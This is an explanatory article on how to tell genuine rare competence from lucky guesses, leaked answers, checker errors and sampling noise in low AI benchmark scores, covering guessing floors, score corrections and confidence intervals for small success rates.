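# How to tell genuine rare competence from guessing, leaked answers and noise in low AI scores

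## What a score of a few percent can consist of

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to measure what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. The score is usually the percentage of tasks on which the system succeeded. Most systems tested today are large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and answer in text.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,500 questions written by experts in dozens of subjects. It excludes candidate questions that leading models of the time could already answer. On the questions without images, the models tested scored between 2.3% and 13.4%.

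A score of 3% on a test of 100 problems has several possible explanations. The model may have solved three problems, guessed three answers correctly, recalled them from a copy of the test, or written three wrong solutions that the marking program accepted. A second run of the same test might give one success, or six.

People still act on such scores. Phan and colleagues list governance among the purposes that precise measurement must serve, and a few percent on a very hard or dangerous task can look like the first sign of an ability that later models will have in full. Developers and regulators who mistake guesses for ability spend effort guarding against something the model cannot do, but if everyone dismisses real successes as luck, nobody monitors the ability as it grows.

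### Items, attempts and checkers

An item is one question or task in a test, and an attempt is one run of a model on one item. The checker determines whether an attempt counts as a success. It can be an answer key, a set of unit tests (small programs that run the model's code and compare the output with the expected output), another kind of program, or a second language model acting as judge. If every item gets the same number of attempts, the score is the fraction of all attempts that the checker accepts.

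A language model draws each next piece of text from a probability distribution, so two attempts at the same item can end differently. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet one probability problem 20 times, and half of the attempts passed. Saying that the model can or cannot solve this problem would be misleading, because its chance of success is somewhere around 50%. That chance differs from item to item.

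Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, assume that each item has a fixed but unknown success probability for a given model and checker. The expected score is the average of these probabilities. In their example, a model succeeds 20% of the time on three quarters of the tasks and 80% of the time on the rest. Its expected score is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 35%, which is not its success rate on either kind of task.

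An average near zero also doesn't show how successes are spread across items. An expected score of 3% on 100 items could come from a model with a 3% chance on every item, or from a model that always passes three items and never passes the other 97. The second model has a narrow but dependable skill, if its successes are real. A model can also score above zero on questions it failed during screening, because a model with a 10 or 20% chance of success on a question will usually fail a single attempt.

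### Genuine and spurious success

Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, which is observed behaviour such as a test score, from competence, the general ability testers want to measure. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) applied this distinction to AI models. It can also extend to single attempts. A genuine solution is a right answer reached by a method that would also work on altered versions of the item. An attempt is a genuine success if the checker accepts a genuine solution, and a spurious success if it accepts any other answer.

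The meaning of "altered versions" matters, as a puzzle from Beger and colleagues shows. They used ConceptARC, a collection of 480 small puzzles on coloured grids, in which the solver sees a few grids before and after some transformation, infers the rule and applies it to a new grid. The text version represents each colour as an arbitrary whole number. In one puzzle, the intended rule is to return the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4, a later Anthropic model, stated a different rule: find the numbers that occur least often, sort them, and return the second smallest, or the only one if there is just one. This rule fitted all the demonstrations and produced the correct grid.

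Suppose the row has three cells in different colours, with the codes 2, 4 and 7. The model's rule returns 4, which is right. If we swap the last two colours, the middle one is 7, but the rule still returns 4. The rule gets two of the six possible orders right, as many as picking a cell at random would on average. A method that works on only a third of the variants does not meet the definition, so the success is spurious.

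Other shortcuts are harder to classify. Huang and colleagues barred models from running code on their mathematics problems because a brute-force search, which tries every possibility, would have solved many of them. Such a search still works when the numbers in a problem change, as long as they stay small, but becomes infeasible when they grow large. Whether it counts as genuine competence depends on which altered versions of a problem the evaluator has in mind, and that depends on the claim the score is supposed to support. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can derive a general formula should include large numbers, but one who only wants to know whether it can solve problems of ordinary size has no reason to. The evaluator therefore has to specify the altered versions before sorting successes into genuine and spurious, and some borderline cases will remain.

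A success can also be genuine under this definition if the model used a method that the designers didn't intend. Beger and colleagues report that o3, an OpenAI model, gave an unintended or incorrect rule for about 27% of its correct grids when the puzzles were in text form, compared with about 7% for human solvers. They regard the unintended rules as mismatches with the abstraction that the puzzle was about, not as wrong. An unintended rule that holds up under every relevant change would count as a genuine success here, so 27% is better read as an upper limit on the spurious share than as an estimate of it. The figure also depends on the rules that the model stated, though the grid followed from the stated rule in over 90% of the cases that the team examined.

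A remembered method raises a different difficulty, because good students also mostly recall and apply techniques in examinations, and nobody calls that cheating. Changing the problem can distinguish a remembered method from a remembered answer. Huang and colleagues had mathematically trained annotators write two new versions of each of 279 hard competition problems. The simple version has a different answer but can be solved by the same method. The hard version looks almost the same as the original, but the original method no longer works on it.

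OpenAI's o1-mini solved 94.3% of the originals, 95.0% of the simple versions and 78.5% of the hard ones. Recalled answers would have been wrong on the simple versions, so nearly all of its successes on the originals were genuine in the sense defined above. MetaMath-13B, a much weaker model, solved 32.3% of the originals from the public training portion of the collection but only 7.3% of their simple versions.

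The drop on the hard versions does not make the earlier successes spurious. Some of it occurs because these versions need more difficult mathematics. The rest points to a limit, because models sometimes applied the old technique where it no longer worked. One original problem asks for the probability that three people chosen at random from ten around a table are sitting side by side, which is 1/12. The hard version adds a condition on the order in which the three speak, which makes the answer 1/36, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes still answered 1/12. Based on 20 errors inspected by hand, Huang and colleagues put the share due to this kind of memorisation at 40% for o1-mini. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones, but the same distinction applies. A success is genuine when a remembered method fits the new problem, but it is evidence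 of a narrower competence if the model also uses that method where it doesn't fit.

A genuine solution must end in a right answer, so the definition gives no credit for partial ability. When Beger and colleagues showed the puzzles as images, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the correct grid for 5.8% of them but stated the intended rule for 23.5%. Most of the puzzles for which it stated the rule still count as failures, because the grids were wrong. But 5.8% is far too low as an estimate of how often the model grasped the puzzles.

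### The score identity

Three quantities connect genuine solutions to the score. Let s be the chance that an attempt is a genuine solution, r the chance that the checker rejects a genuine solution, and a the chance that the checker accepts an attempt that is not one. Take 1,000 attempts with s = 3%, r = 10% and a = 2%. On average 30 attempts are genuine solutions, and the checker accepts 27 of them. The other 970 are not, and the checker accepts 2% of those, about 19. The score is 46 in 1,000, or 4.6%. In general:

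expected score = s(1 − r) + (1 − s)a

The first term is the rate of genuine successes, and the second is the rate of spurious ones. The formula is exact for a whole test if r is a share of all the genuine solutions and a is a share of all the other attempts, even when both vary from item to item.

A single score cannot determine three unknowns. With r = 0, a model with s = 3% and a = 0 has an expected score of 3%, and so has a model with s = 0 and a = 3%. Many other combinations land in the same place:

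| s (genuine solutions) | r (genuine solutions rejected) | a (other attempts accepted) | Expected score | Share of successes that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0% | 0% | 3.0% | 100% |
| 5% | 40% | 0% | 3.0% | 100% |
| 1.5% | 0% | 1.5% | 3.0% | 50% |
| 1% | 10% | 2.1% | 3.0% | 30% |
| 0% | 0% | 3% | 3.0% | 0% |

Something close to the bottom row occurs on individual items. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected 32 mathematics problems that a small model answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, with unsound reasoning behind every correct answer. They picked the problems for this property, so the set does not show how common it is. They also count some reasoning as unsound that is not spurious, such as dividing by x without checking that x is not zero, which would still give the right answer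 in most altered versions of the problem.

There are three routes into a.

The first is a lucky match, where the final answer happens to be right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different dates, all wrong. If guesses at such questions were spread evenly over the year, about one in 365 would be right, and guessing doesn't lower the score when a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero. The score expected from guessing alone, called the guessing floor, depends on the answer format. Bad reasoning can also be lucky. Mang and colleagues give the example of simplifying 16/64 by striking out both sixes, which gives the correct answer, 1/4. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of model reasoning on physics questions, one question was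 how many values of a certain kind lie below 14. The model's argument failed, but the values it had counted do lie below 14, so its count was correct.

Leakage, also called contamination, is a model's access to the test items or their answers before or during the test. The model then gives a right answer that it did not work out, and the checker scores it like any other right answer.

In a false accept, the checker passes a wrong answer. The opposite error, a false reject, is the source of r. For instance, Beger and colleagues followed the usual rule for such puzzles and counted a grid only if it came in the requested format, so a correct grid in the wrong format scored zero.

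*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) presents this identity as the classical misclassification relationship and credits the estimator that follows from it to Rogan and Gladen (1978). The original use was for imperfect screening tests, where the share of people who test positive differs from the share who have the disease. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) use the same equation for language models that judge other models, but their s is the judge's sensitivity, which is 1 − r here. These works separate right answers from wrong ones, so the second term includes only wrong answers that are accepted. Here, a is larger because the second term covers everything except genuine solutions, including lucky and leaked answers that even a perfect checker would accept.

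At low scores, the second term matters a lot even when a is small. When s is 3%, there are about 32 other attempts for every genuine solution, so the judge cancels the effect of its rejections if it accepts wrong answers at only about 1/32 of the rate r. Any higher rate inflates the score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give the general rule in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. In the symbols used here, the expected score is above s whenever s is below a/(a + r). For a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, the expected score is therefore too high at every true accuracy below 75%.

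Even a strict checker can accept more wrong answers than correct ones when the model being tested rarely succeeds. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic checkers, cites a measurement in which the checking model AceMath-7B-RM accepted 2.0% of wrong responses and rejected 39.2% of correct ones. At those rates, a model that answers correctly 3% of the time (s = 3%) would have an expected score of 3.8%, and slightly more than half of its accepted answers would be wrong. The wrong responses in that measurement were artificially corrupted, so the rates on real attempts may differ. An evaluator who has measured a checker's error rates can correct the score for them, but not for luck or leakage.

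### Sampling noise

The identity describes the expected score, which is the average over endless repetitions of the test. An actual test gives one observed score, which can fall above or below that average. Suppose a model makes one attempt at each of 100 items, with a 3% chance of an accepted answer on each. The expected score is 3%, but the chance of no successes is about 5%, and the chance of six or more is about 8%. A score of zero is therefore poor evidence that the success probability is zero. Milletarì and Kundu make the same point about single items.

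Noise changes the observed score but not s, r or a, and it can push the score down as easily as up. Its size depends on how the success probabilities are spread over the items. A model that always passes three items and always fails the other 97 scores exactly 3% on every run. In practice, single attempts can vary a good deal while the total barely moves. When Beger and colleagues ran three models three times each on 48 puzzles, overall accuracy was stable, but the rule that a model stated fell into the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases.

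More attempts can make the noise on a given set of items as small as we like, but they do not separate s from a. Even if a million attempts established an expected score of 3.00%, every row of the table above would still fit it.

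## How much a model can score by guessing

The guessing floor is the score expected from a model that cannot solve any item but guesses as well as the format allows. An evaluator can calculate it before running any model. On a multiple-choice question with m options, a uniform guess, which gives every option the same chance, is right with probability 1/m. A test of only four-option questions therefore has a floor of 25%. When formats differ between items, the floor is the average chance of a correct guess across all items. Mistakes in the answer key don't change this floor, because a uniform guess matches a wrongly marked option as often as the right one.

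### Correcting a score for guessing

The classical correction for guessing comes from human examinations. If a test-taker gets R questions right and W wrong, and leaves the rest blank, then:

corrected score = R − W/(m − 1)

The formula assumes that the test-taker knows some answers and guesses uniformly on the other questions. Of G guesses, on average G/m are right and G(m − 1)/m are wrong. Dividing the number of wrong answers by m − 1 therefore gives the expected number of lucky guesses, G/m, and subtracting this from the number of right answers leaves the number the test-taker knew. For example, a model that knows 10 answers on a test of 100 five-option questions and guesses on the other 90 will on average guess 18 right and 72 wrong, for a total of 28 right. Its corrected score is 28 − 72/4 = 10.

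When the model answers every question, the correction in shares is (score − 1/m)/(1 − 1/m). This is the score identity solved for s, with r = 0 and a = 1/m.

The correction can change how two scores compare. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 four-option questions in graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which documents a framework for running AI systems on many benchmarks, gives an accuracy of about 65% for experts in the relevant field and about 34% for non-experts with web access. Before the correction, the non-experts' score is about half the experts' score. After it, the scores are about 53% and 12%, so the non-experts' score is less than a quarter of the experts'.

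The formula overstates how many answers a model knows when the model has partial knowledge. Suppose a model cannot solve any of 100 five-option questions but can rule out two wrong options on each. If it guesses among the other three, it gets about 33 right and 67 wrong, so its corrected score is about 17 instead of 0. The formula can also err in the other direction, when a tempting wrong option attracts the model. With 10 right answers and 90 wrong ones, the corrected score is 10 − 90/4 = −12.5, but a model cannot know a negative number of answers.

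The formula also removes only the average amount of luck. A pure guesser gets 20 of these 100 questions right on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of typical distance from the average) of 4. The correction lowers the average to zero but raises the standard deviation to 5, so about one guesser in five would still have a corrected score of 5 or more.

Announcing the penalty in advance also changes the incentive to guess. On a five-option question, a blind guess gains one point with probability 1/5 and loses a quarter of a point with probability 4/5, so on average it gains nothing. Humanity's Last Exam has no such penalty, and *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* points out that its main metric gives no credit for "I don't know". The safest assumption is that models taking such a test guess whenever they don't know the answer.

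### The floor of Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam mixes multiple-choice questions with questions that require an exact answer, so its floor is not obvious. A post on a personal website, *Humanity's Last Exam baseline*, sorts the questions by type and assigns a chance of a lucky answer to each type:

| Type of answer | Items | Chance per guess | Expected lucky answers |
|---|---|---|---|
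| Multiple choice | 590 | 16.25% | 95.9 |
| Simple number | 557 | 0.1% | 0.6 |
| Yes or no | 38 | 50% | 19.0 |
| Fraction | 30 | 0.01% | 0.0 |
| Single letter | 19 | 3.85% | 0.7 |
| Anything more complex | 1,264 | 0% | 0.0 |
| Total | 2,498 | | 116.2 |

Dividing 116.2 by 2,500 gives a floor of 4.65%. The listed items total only 2,498, but the two missing items could raise the floor by at most 0.04 percentage points, which would happen if both were yes/no questions.

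According to the post, its numbers came from Claude, so they need checking. The test's makers, who are the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors, put the multiple-choice share at 24%, with five or more options per question, in their paper *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). The post's figures fit this, since its 590 multiple-choice items are 23.6% of the test and its 16.25% average chance of guessing correctly corresponds to about six options. *ReThinker* (2026), which tests a method for scientific reasoning, also gives 24% for the 2,158 questions without images. Even if every multiple-choice question had five options, the guessing floor would rise only to about 5.5%.

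The post includes a program that loads the question file, sorts the answers by type and simulates 20 random guessers, which scored 4.63% on average. This result supports the counts and the arithmetic, but it can't support the assumptions about how a model guesses because the simulation relies on much the same assumptions.

Individual guessers' scores would scatter around the floor with a standard deviation of about 9.5 right answers, or 0.38 percentage points. This is the square root of the summed item variances, each p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a lucky answer. About 95% of uniform guessers would score between 3.9% and 5.4%. The post was written in response to a score of 4.8%, which is less than half a standard deviation above the floor. The model that scored it has 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), which is very small for a language model.

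#### Scores below the floor

Several much larger models did worse. The makers report 2.7% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, 4.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 4.6% for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4o's score is about 68 right answers, five standard deviations below the 116 a uniform guesser would average and far too low to be bad luck.

The way the questions were selected may explain this. Before accepting a question, the makers tested it on several leading models, including these three. They kept an exact-answer question only if every model failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one model got it right. They allowed one correct answer because it could be a lucky guess.

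This screening pushes a model's score below the floor only if the model tends to repeat its mistakes. A truly random guesser picks afresh each time, so having failed a question once doesn't affect its next attempt.

Suppose a model cannot solve any of 100 five-option questions. On 50 of them it always picks the same option, which is right on 10. On the other 50 it picks at random and also gets 10 right on average. If we remove every question it got right and test it again, it will fail the 40 remaining questions where it always picks the same option, and get about 8 right of the 40 where it picks at random. Its new score is about 8 out of 80, or 10%, which is half the 20% floor, though the model has not changed.

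This makes it harder to compare models. A later model that wasn't used in the screening may tend to guess different answers, so its score could be closer to 4.65% than GPT-4o's is, even if it solved no more questions. A model can also score below the floor and still have solved some questions. GPT-4o's 68 right answers could include some genuine solutions and fewer lucky guesses than a uniform guesser would get.

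The test's makers warn that "small inflections close to zero accuracy are not strongly indicative of progress". Models did better on multiple-choice questions than on exact-answer ones, and the makers attribute the non-zero scores to randomness in the models' answers. They chose not to filter the questions more aggressively, and they consider the models' true capability floor on this test an open question.

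Leading models have since scored well above this range. The same paper reports 21.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 25.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5. A model that got every multiple-choice and yes/no question right and failed everything else would score about 25%, so guessing can explain only a small part of such results. Stanford's AIMS lab hosts item-by-item results on 1,792 of the questions from Phan and colleagues, in which Gemini 3 Pro averages 45.7%. These averages are not comparable with standard scores, because the collection covers only 39% of the possible pairs of model and question, and Gemini 2.5 Pro averages only 16.5% in it. The score expected from guessing still matters for small models, and it will matter for leading models again whenever a new test is so hard that they score near zero.

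### Why uniform guessing understates the floor

The 4.65% figure applies to a model that guesses uniformly from a fixed set of answers. Real models choose some answers more often than others, and the ones they favor can match the answer key.

For answers that a model writes out itself, let g(x) be the share of its guesses that go to answer x, and let k(x) be the share of items whose right answer is x. If the guesses carry no information about the individual item, the chance of a correct guess is the sum of g(x)k(x) over all possible answers. This sum is 1/N if either distribution is uniform over the N possible answers. Skewed guesses raise it above 1/N only if they favour answers that are also common among the right answers.

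Models' numeric guesses are skewed toward round numbers. In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) gave 205 models strings of identical symbols and asked how many symbols there were. Every model whose limit they could determine eventually lost count, at a median length of 50 symbols. Answers that missed by more than ten clustered at round numbers, regardless of the true count. The effect of this skew on the score from guessing depends on the test, and it would help little on a test with few round answers.

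Answer keys are skewed too, often towards small numbers. One sample question from Humanity's Last Exam asks how many paired tendons a particular bone in hummingbirds supports. The simulated guesser in the post picks a whole number between −100 and 1,000, so its chance of being right is below 0.1%. Anyone who guesses a small positive number, as most people would, has a much better chance.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the numbers 0 to 4 is the right answer to 5% of the 557 number questions, and that a model guesses each of them 10% of the time. These five numbers alone would give the model a 2.5% chance of guessing each question correctly (5 × 0.10 × 0.05), 25 times the chance in the table. The model would get about 13 more questions right by luck, and the floor would rise from 4.65% to about 5.2%.

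An evaluator can estimate this effect by shuffling the answer key among items of the same format and scoring the model's answers against the shuffled key. Any matches come from shared preferences, because the key's answers no longer belong to their questions. The method misses luck that depends on a question's content, such as a guess made after ruling out some answers.

Some of the 1,264 complex answers should also have a guessing chance above zero. A sample chemistry question asks for the types of two successive ring-closing reactions and of one further reaction. The required notation gives each ring closure a number and one of two directions. A guesser who knows that the number is usually 4, 6 or 8 has six possibilities for each ring closure and 36 for the pair. The chance of getting the whole answer right is a few percent at best, but the table lists it as zero.

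#### Three-digit competition answers

Every answer in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition that evaluators often use to test models, is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a uniform random guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. Across the 30 problems in the two papers set each year, a model guessing this way has a 3% chance of getting at least one right.

But the wording of a problem usually excludes most of the 1,000 numbers. The answer may have to be even, or a divisor of some number in the problem, or smaller than an obvious upper limit. If this leaves 50 equally plausible candidates for each problem, a guess has a 2% chance of being right. A model that guesses on all 30 problems then has about a 45% chance of getting at least one right, which would give it a score of at least 3.3%.

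Narrowing down the candidates is a real skill, but the success is still spurious under the definition used here, because guessing among the 50 candidates would usually fail on an altered version of the problem.

#### Options that give the answer away

The options of a multiple-choice question can contain clues. Another sample question from Humanity's Last Exam defines a random process on graphs (networks of points and links) and asks on which of five classes of graphs the process always behaves in a certain way. One option is the class of all connected graphs, and three others are narrower classes of connected graphs. If the process behaved this way on every connected graph, those three options would also be right. Since only one option can be right, we can rule out the broad class without analysing the process, which raises the chance of a lucky guess from 20% to 25%.

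Other clues are even easier to use. The right option may be longer or more carefully qualified than the rest, or the wrong options may all be variations on it. An evaluator can measure these effects by showing a model the options without the question and asking it to choose. The model's accuracy on this test is called a choices-only baseline, and a score clearly above 1/m shows that the options contain clues to the answer.

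If a model picked the right option in this way on 25% of the multiple-choice questions in Humanity's Last Exam, instead of the 16.25% in the table, the floor would be 6.7%. The 25% is assumed, but the calculation shows that a modest weakness in the options can add two points to the score.

A choices-only baseline is hard to interpret. A knowledgeable model may work out the missing question from the options and answer it, rather than just picking the longest option. A model that can exploit clues when it sees only the options may also ignore them when it sees the whole question. The baseline is therefore best used as a warning about the test. Subtracting it from a model's score would count every answer that could be guessed from the options as a guess.

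#### The best of several guessers

Evaluators often try many prompts or settings and report the best result. Comparing that result with the average guesser's score is unfair, because the best of several guessers also beats the average. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, propose comparing the best of t results with the best score among t random guessers.

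Let F(k) be the probability that one guesser gets at most k items right. The best of t independent guessers gets at most k right only if all of them do, which has probability F(k)^t. So the probability that the best one gets exactly k right is:

P(best = k) = F(k)^t − F(k − 1)^t

The stronger baseline is the average of k over these probabilities, divided by the number of items. On 100 two-option questions, one guesser averages 50%, while the best of ten averages 57.5%. With 1,000 questions, it takes more than 10,000 guessers for the baseline to reach 57.5%, because guessers' percentage scores vary less on longer tests.

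Yauney and Mimno applied this to six small models on 16 multiple-choice tasks. For prompts with one, two and four worked examples, they tried up to 200 different sets of examples and kept the best result. This gave 288 combinations of model, task and prompt length. The best result beat the ordinary floor in 255 of them, but in 56 of those 255 (22%) it did not beat the best of as many random guessers as sets tried. This stronger baseline also better predicted whether the chosen prompt would beat chance on new questions.

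On Humanity's Last Exam, the best score among ten uniform guessers would average about 5.2%. Picking the best of several attempts inflates the score proportionally more when the expected score from guessing is close to zero. In ten attempts at the 30 competition problems, a uniform guesser has a 26% chance of getting a right answer in at least one attempt, compared with 3% for a single attempt. If that happens, reporting only the best attempt gives a score of at least 3.3%. Guessing raises the score even more if each item counts as solved after any one success in many attempts, as in pass@k.

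The stronger baseline depends on an accurate count of the prompts tested, which developers don't always report. It also assumes that guesses from different prompts are independent. Different prompts for the same model often produce the same guesses, so testing 200 prompts may give the model far fewer than 200 independent chances to score well by luck, which would make the baseline too strict.

### Making answers harder to guess

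Requiring an exact answer removes the list of options and most of the guessing floor. By the counts in the table, the questions in Humanity's Last Exam that are neither multiple-choice nor yes/no have a floor of about 0.07%. But the makers class the 38 yes/no questions as exact-answer questions, which raises the floor of the exact-answer part to about 1.1%. The floor depends more on the number of plausible answers than on the name of the format. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* describes marking GPQA Diamond by exact match on the option letter, which is unambiguous but leaves the floor at 25%.

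Grading also varies in strictness. Humanity's Last Exam instructs the judging model to accept a number within a small margin of error, which makes a correct guess slightly more likely. A stricter match would reject more genuine solutions that are rounded or written differently.

Reporting accuracy separately for each question format takes almost no extra work, and Humanity's Last Exam does it. A score of 4% that comes entirely from multiple-choice questions could be explained by guessing alone. The same score from questions with long, complex answers would mean 100 correct answers that uniform guessing could hardly produce, although leaked answers or a lenient checker still could.

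#### Answers too large to guess

Test designers can make guessing harder by choosing problems whose answers are very large numbers or complicated expressions. How well this works depends on how many answers a guesser would consider, which can be far fewer than the number of digits suggests. A uniform guess at a 19-digit number has practically no chance of success, but some 19-digit numbers have short formulas. The number of ways to arrange 20 different objects in a row, for example, is 20 factorial (20 × 19 × 18 and so on down to 1). For a harder counting problem about 20 objects, a model might try 20 factorial, half of it, or twice it, all of which have 19 digits. If one of these is right, a model that picks among the three at random has a one-in-three chance of success.

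A model may also work out a few small cases, spot a pattern and extend it to a large case without showing that the pattern holds. That method might well work on altered versions of the problem, so the success may not be entirely spurious. Designers can avoid questions whose answers have an obvious form, but this rules out many worthwhile ones, such as whether a statement is true. An evaluator can look for guessable items by having models answer without a chain of thought, though a correct answer given this way isn't always a guess.

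#### More options and reshuffled options

Going from five options to ten halves the score a model can expect from guessing, provided that the added options are plausible. Options that a model can dismiss at once don't lower it. Phan and colleagues encouraged contributors to change details such as the number of options when a model reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

A stronger defence against guessing is to ask the same question several times with the options in a different order, and give credit only if the model is right every time. If a model guesses at random each time, its chance of getting credit on a question with m options falls from 1/m to (1/m)^j when the question is asked j times. With four options and four repetitions, it drops from 25% to about 0.4%. A model that always picks the first option also fails, unless the right option comes first in every order.

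Reshuffling the options does not filter out lucky answers that come from a consistent preference for certain content. Suppose a model always chooses the longest of four options, and this is right on 25 of 100 questions. It chooses the same text in every order, so all 25 lucky answers survive the reshuffling. The persistent errors that explain scores below the floor show that such preferences are common enough to matter.

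The requirement also penalises real but unreliable ability. If a model has an 80% chance of solving a question on each presentation, and the attempts are independent, it passes all four only 41% of the time. At low scores, this can remove many of the genuine successes an evaluator is looking for.

Shuffling the answer options only once is a much weaker safeguard. The framework in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* shuffles the options of GPQA Diamond into the same order for every run. This can stop a model from scoring by recalling the original option letters, but a model that guesses uniformly at random still gets a quarter of the questions right on average.

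## Confidence intervals for small success rates

A model that gets 1 of 100 items right has an observed score of 1%, but its expected score could plausibly be 0.1% or 5%. A confidence interval gives a range of expected scores that fit the result. Evaluators compute it with a method whose intervals contain the true expected score in a stated share of repeated experiments, usually 95%. The expected score includes spurious successes, so an interval entirely above zero doesn't show that the model solved anything.

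### The binomial model and the usual interval

Suppose a model makes n independent attempts, each with the same probability p of success. The chance of exactly c successes follows the binomial distribution:

P(c successes) = C(n, c) × p^c × (1 − p)^(n − c)

Here C(n, c) is the number of ways to choose which c of the n attempts succeed. Real items differ in difficulty, but the binomial model holds exactly if the evaluator draws items at random from a very large pool and gives each a single attempt, because every draw then has the same overall chance of success. On a fixed set of items, unequal difficulty makes the number of successes vary less than the model predicts, so binomial intervals tend to be too wide.

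The usual interval starts from the observed rate, p̂ = c/n, and its standard error, an estimate of how far p̂ typically falls from p:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

The usual 95% confidence interval relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell-shaped normal curve. About 95% of the area under that curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends standard errors based on this theorem for tests of language models. They work well when a test has many items and the score is not close to 0% or 100%.

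The standard 95% confidence interval, which is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, fails when the rate is near zero. For 1 success in 100 attempts, it runs from −0.95% to 2.95%, although a success rate can't be negative. For 0 in 100, the standard error is zero, so the interval has no width, even though 100 failures don't prove that the model can never succeed. One reason is that the formula assumes a symmetric bell curve, while the distribution of success counts is skewed near zero because counts can't be negative. The formula also calculates the standard error from the observed rate, so an unlucky run produces both a low estimate and a narrow interval around it.

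### Three intervals that work near zero

The Wilson interval keeps the normal curve but calculates the standard error from the candidate rate p instead of the observed one. It contains every p for which p̂ lies within 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) of p. Solving that condition for p, with z = 1.96, gives the limits:

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution directly. Its lower limit is the rate at which c or more successes would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper limit is the rate at which c or fewer would. In terms of the beta distribution, a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 with two adjustable parameters, the limits are:

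lower = 2.5% point of Beta(c, n − c + 1)

upper = 97.5% point of Beta(c + 1, n − c)

When c = 0, the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/n).

The third interval is Bayesian, so it starts from a prior, a distribution that describes what we believe about p before seeing any data. If the prior treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the distribution after c successes in n attempts (the posterior) is Beta(c + 1, n − c + 1), and the interval runs from its 2.5% point to its 97.5% point. Given the prior and the data, p lies in this interval with probability 95%. For a confidence interval, the 95% refers to the share of intervals that contain p over many repetitions, not to any single interval.

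For 100 attempts, the limits are:

| Successes | Usual interval | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson | Beta posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.70% | 0% to 3.62% | 0.03% to 3.59% |
| 1 | −0.95% to 2.95% | 0.18% to 5.45% | 0.03% to 5.45% | 0.24% to 5.39% |
| 3 | −0.34% to 6.34% | 1.03% to 8.45% | 0.62% to 8.52% | 1.09% to 8.44% |

The three better methods give nearly the same upper limits, but their lower limits differ much more. After one success, the Beta lower limit is almost ten times the Clopper–Pearson one. The choice of method therefore matters most when arguing that a model's rate is above some small value.

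The Beta interval also excludes zero after 100 failures, but only because the method cuts 2.5% off each end of the posterior. This is not evidence that the model can succeed. Cutting 5% off the upper end alone gives an interval of 0% to 2.92%.

#### How often each interval is right

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested these methods on simulated results, where the true rate is known. They drew 100 true rates uniformly between 0 and 1 and, for each rate, generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), or 80,000 sets in all. They then measured each method's coverage, the share of its intervals that contained the true rate.

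Bowyer and colleagues found that with 100 items, the usual 95% interval covered the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse on smaller sets. Bootstrap intervals, which are calculated by resampling the observed results many times to measure how much the average varies, were also too narrow. Wilson and Beta intervals came close to their stated coverage at every size. Clopper–Pearson intervals were wider than necessary, so the researchers recommend Wilson or Beta intervals.

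They also found the failures near the extremes in real results. On a 20-question test in which models had to spell words by calling one tool per letter, some of the usual intervals had zero width and others extended below 0% or above 100%.

The 92.5% figure understates the problem for low scores, because only one in twenty of the simulated rates was below 5%. We can calculate the coverage exactly for a true rate of 1% and 100 attempts. The usual interval contains 1% only if the model succeeds between one and five times, which happens about 63% of the time. Most of the misses are runs with no success. Wilson and Beta intervals contain 1% about 92% of the time, since both exclude it after three or more successes. Clopper–Pearson intervals contain it about 98% of the time.

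The expected number of successes is a better guide to the usual interval's coverage than the number of items. Even with 300 items, a true rate of 1% gives only three expected successes, and coverage is about 80%, the same as for a true rate of 3% on 100 items.

Clopper–Pearson seems the better choice for a claim about a rate near zero, despite the recommendation, because its coverage is at least 95% at every true rate. Wilson and Beta intervals had good coverage in the simulations, but that coverage was averaged over rates that were mostly far from zero.

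### The rule of three

If a model never succeeds, only the upper limit is of interest, and the whole 5% error allowance can go to that side. The limit is then the rate at which n failures in a row would have a probability of 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and the upper limit is about 3/n.

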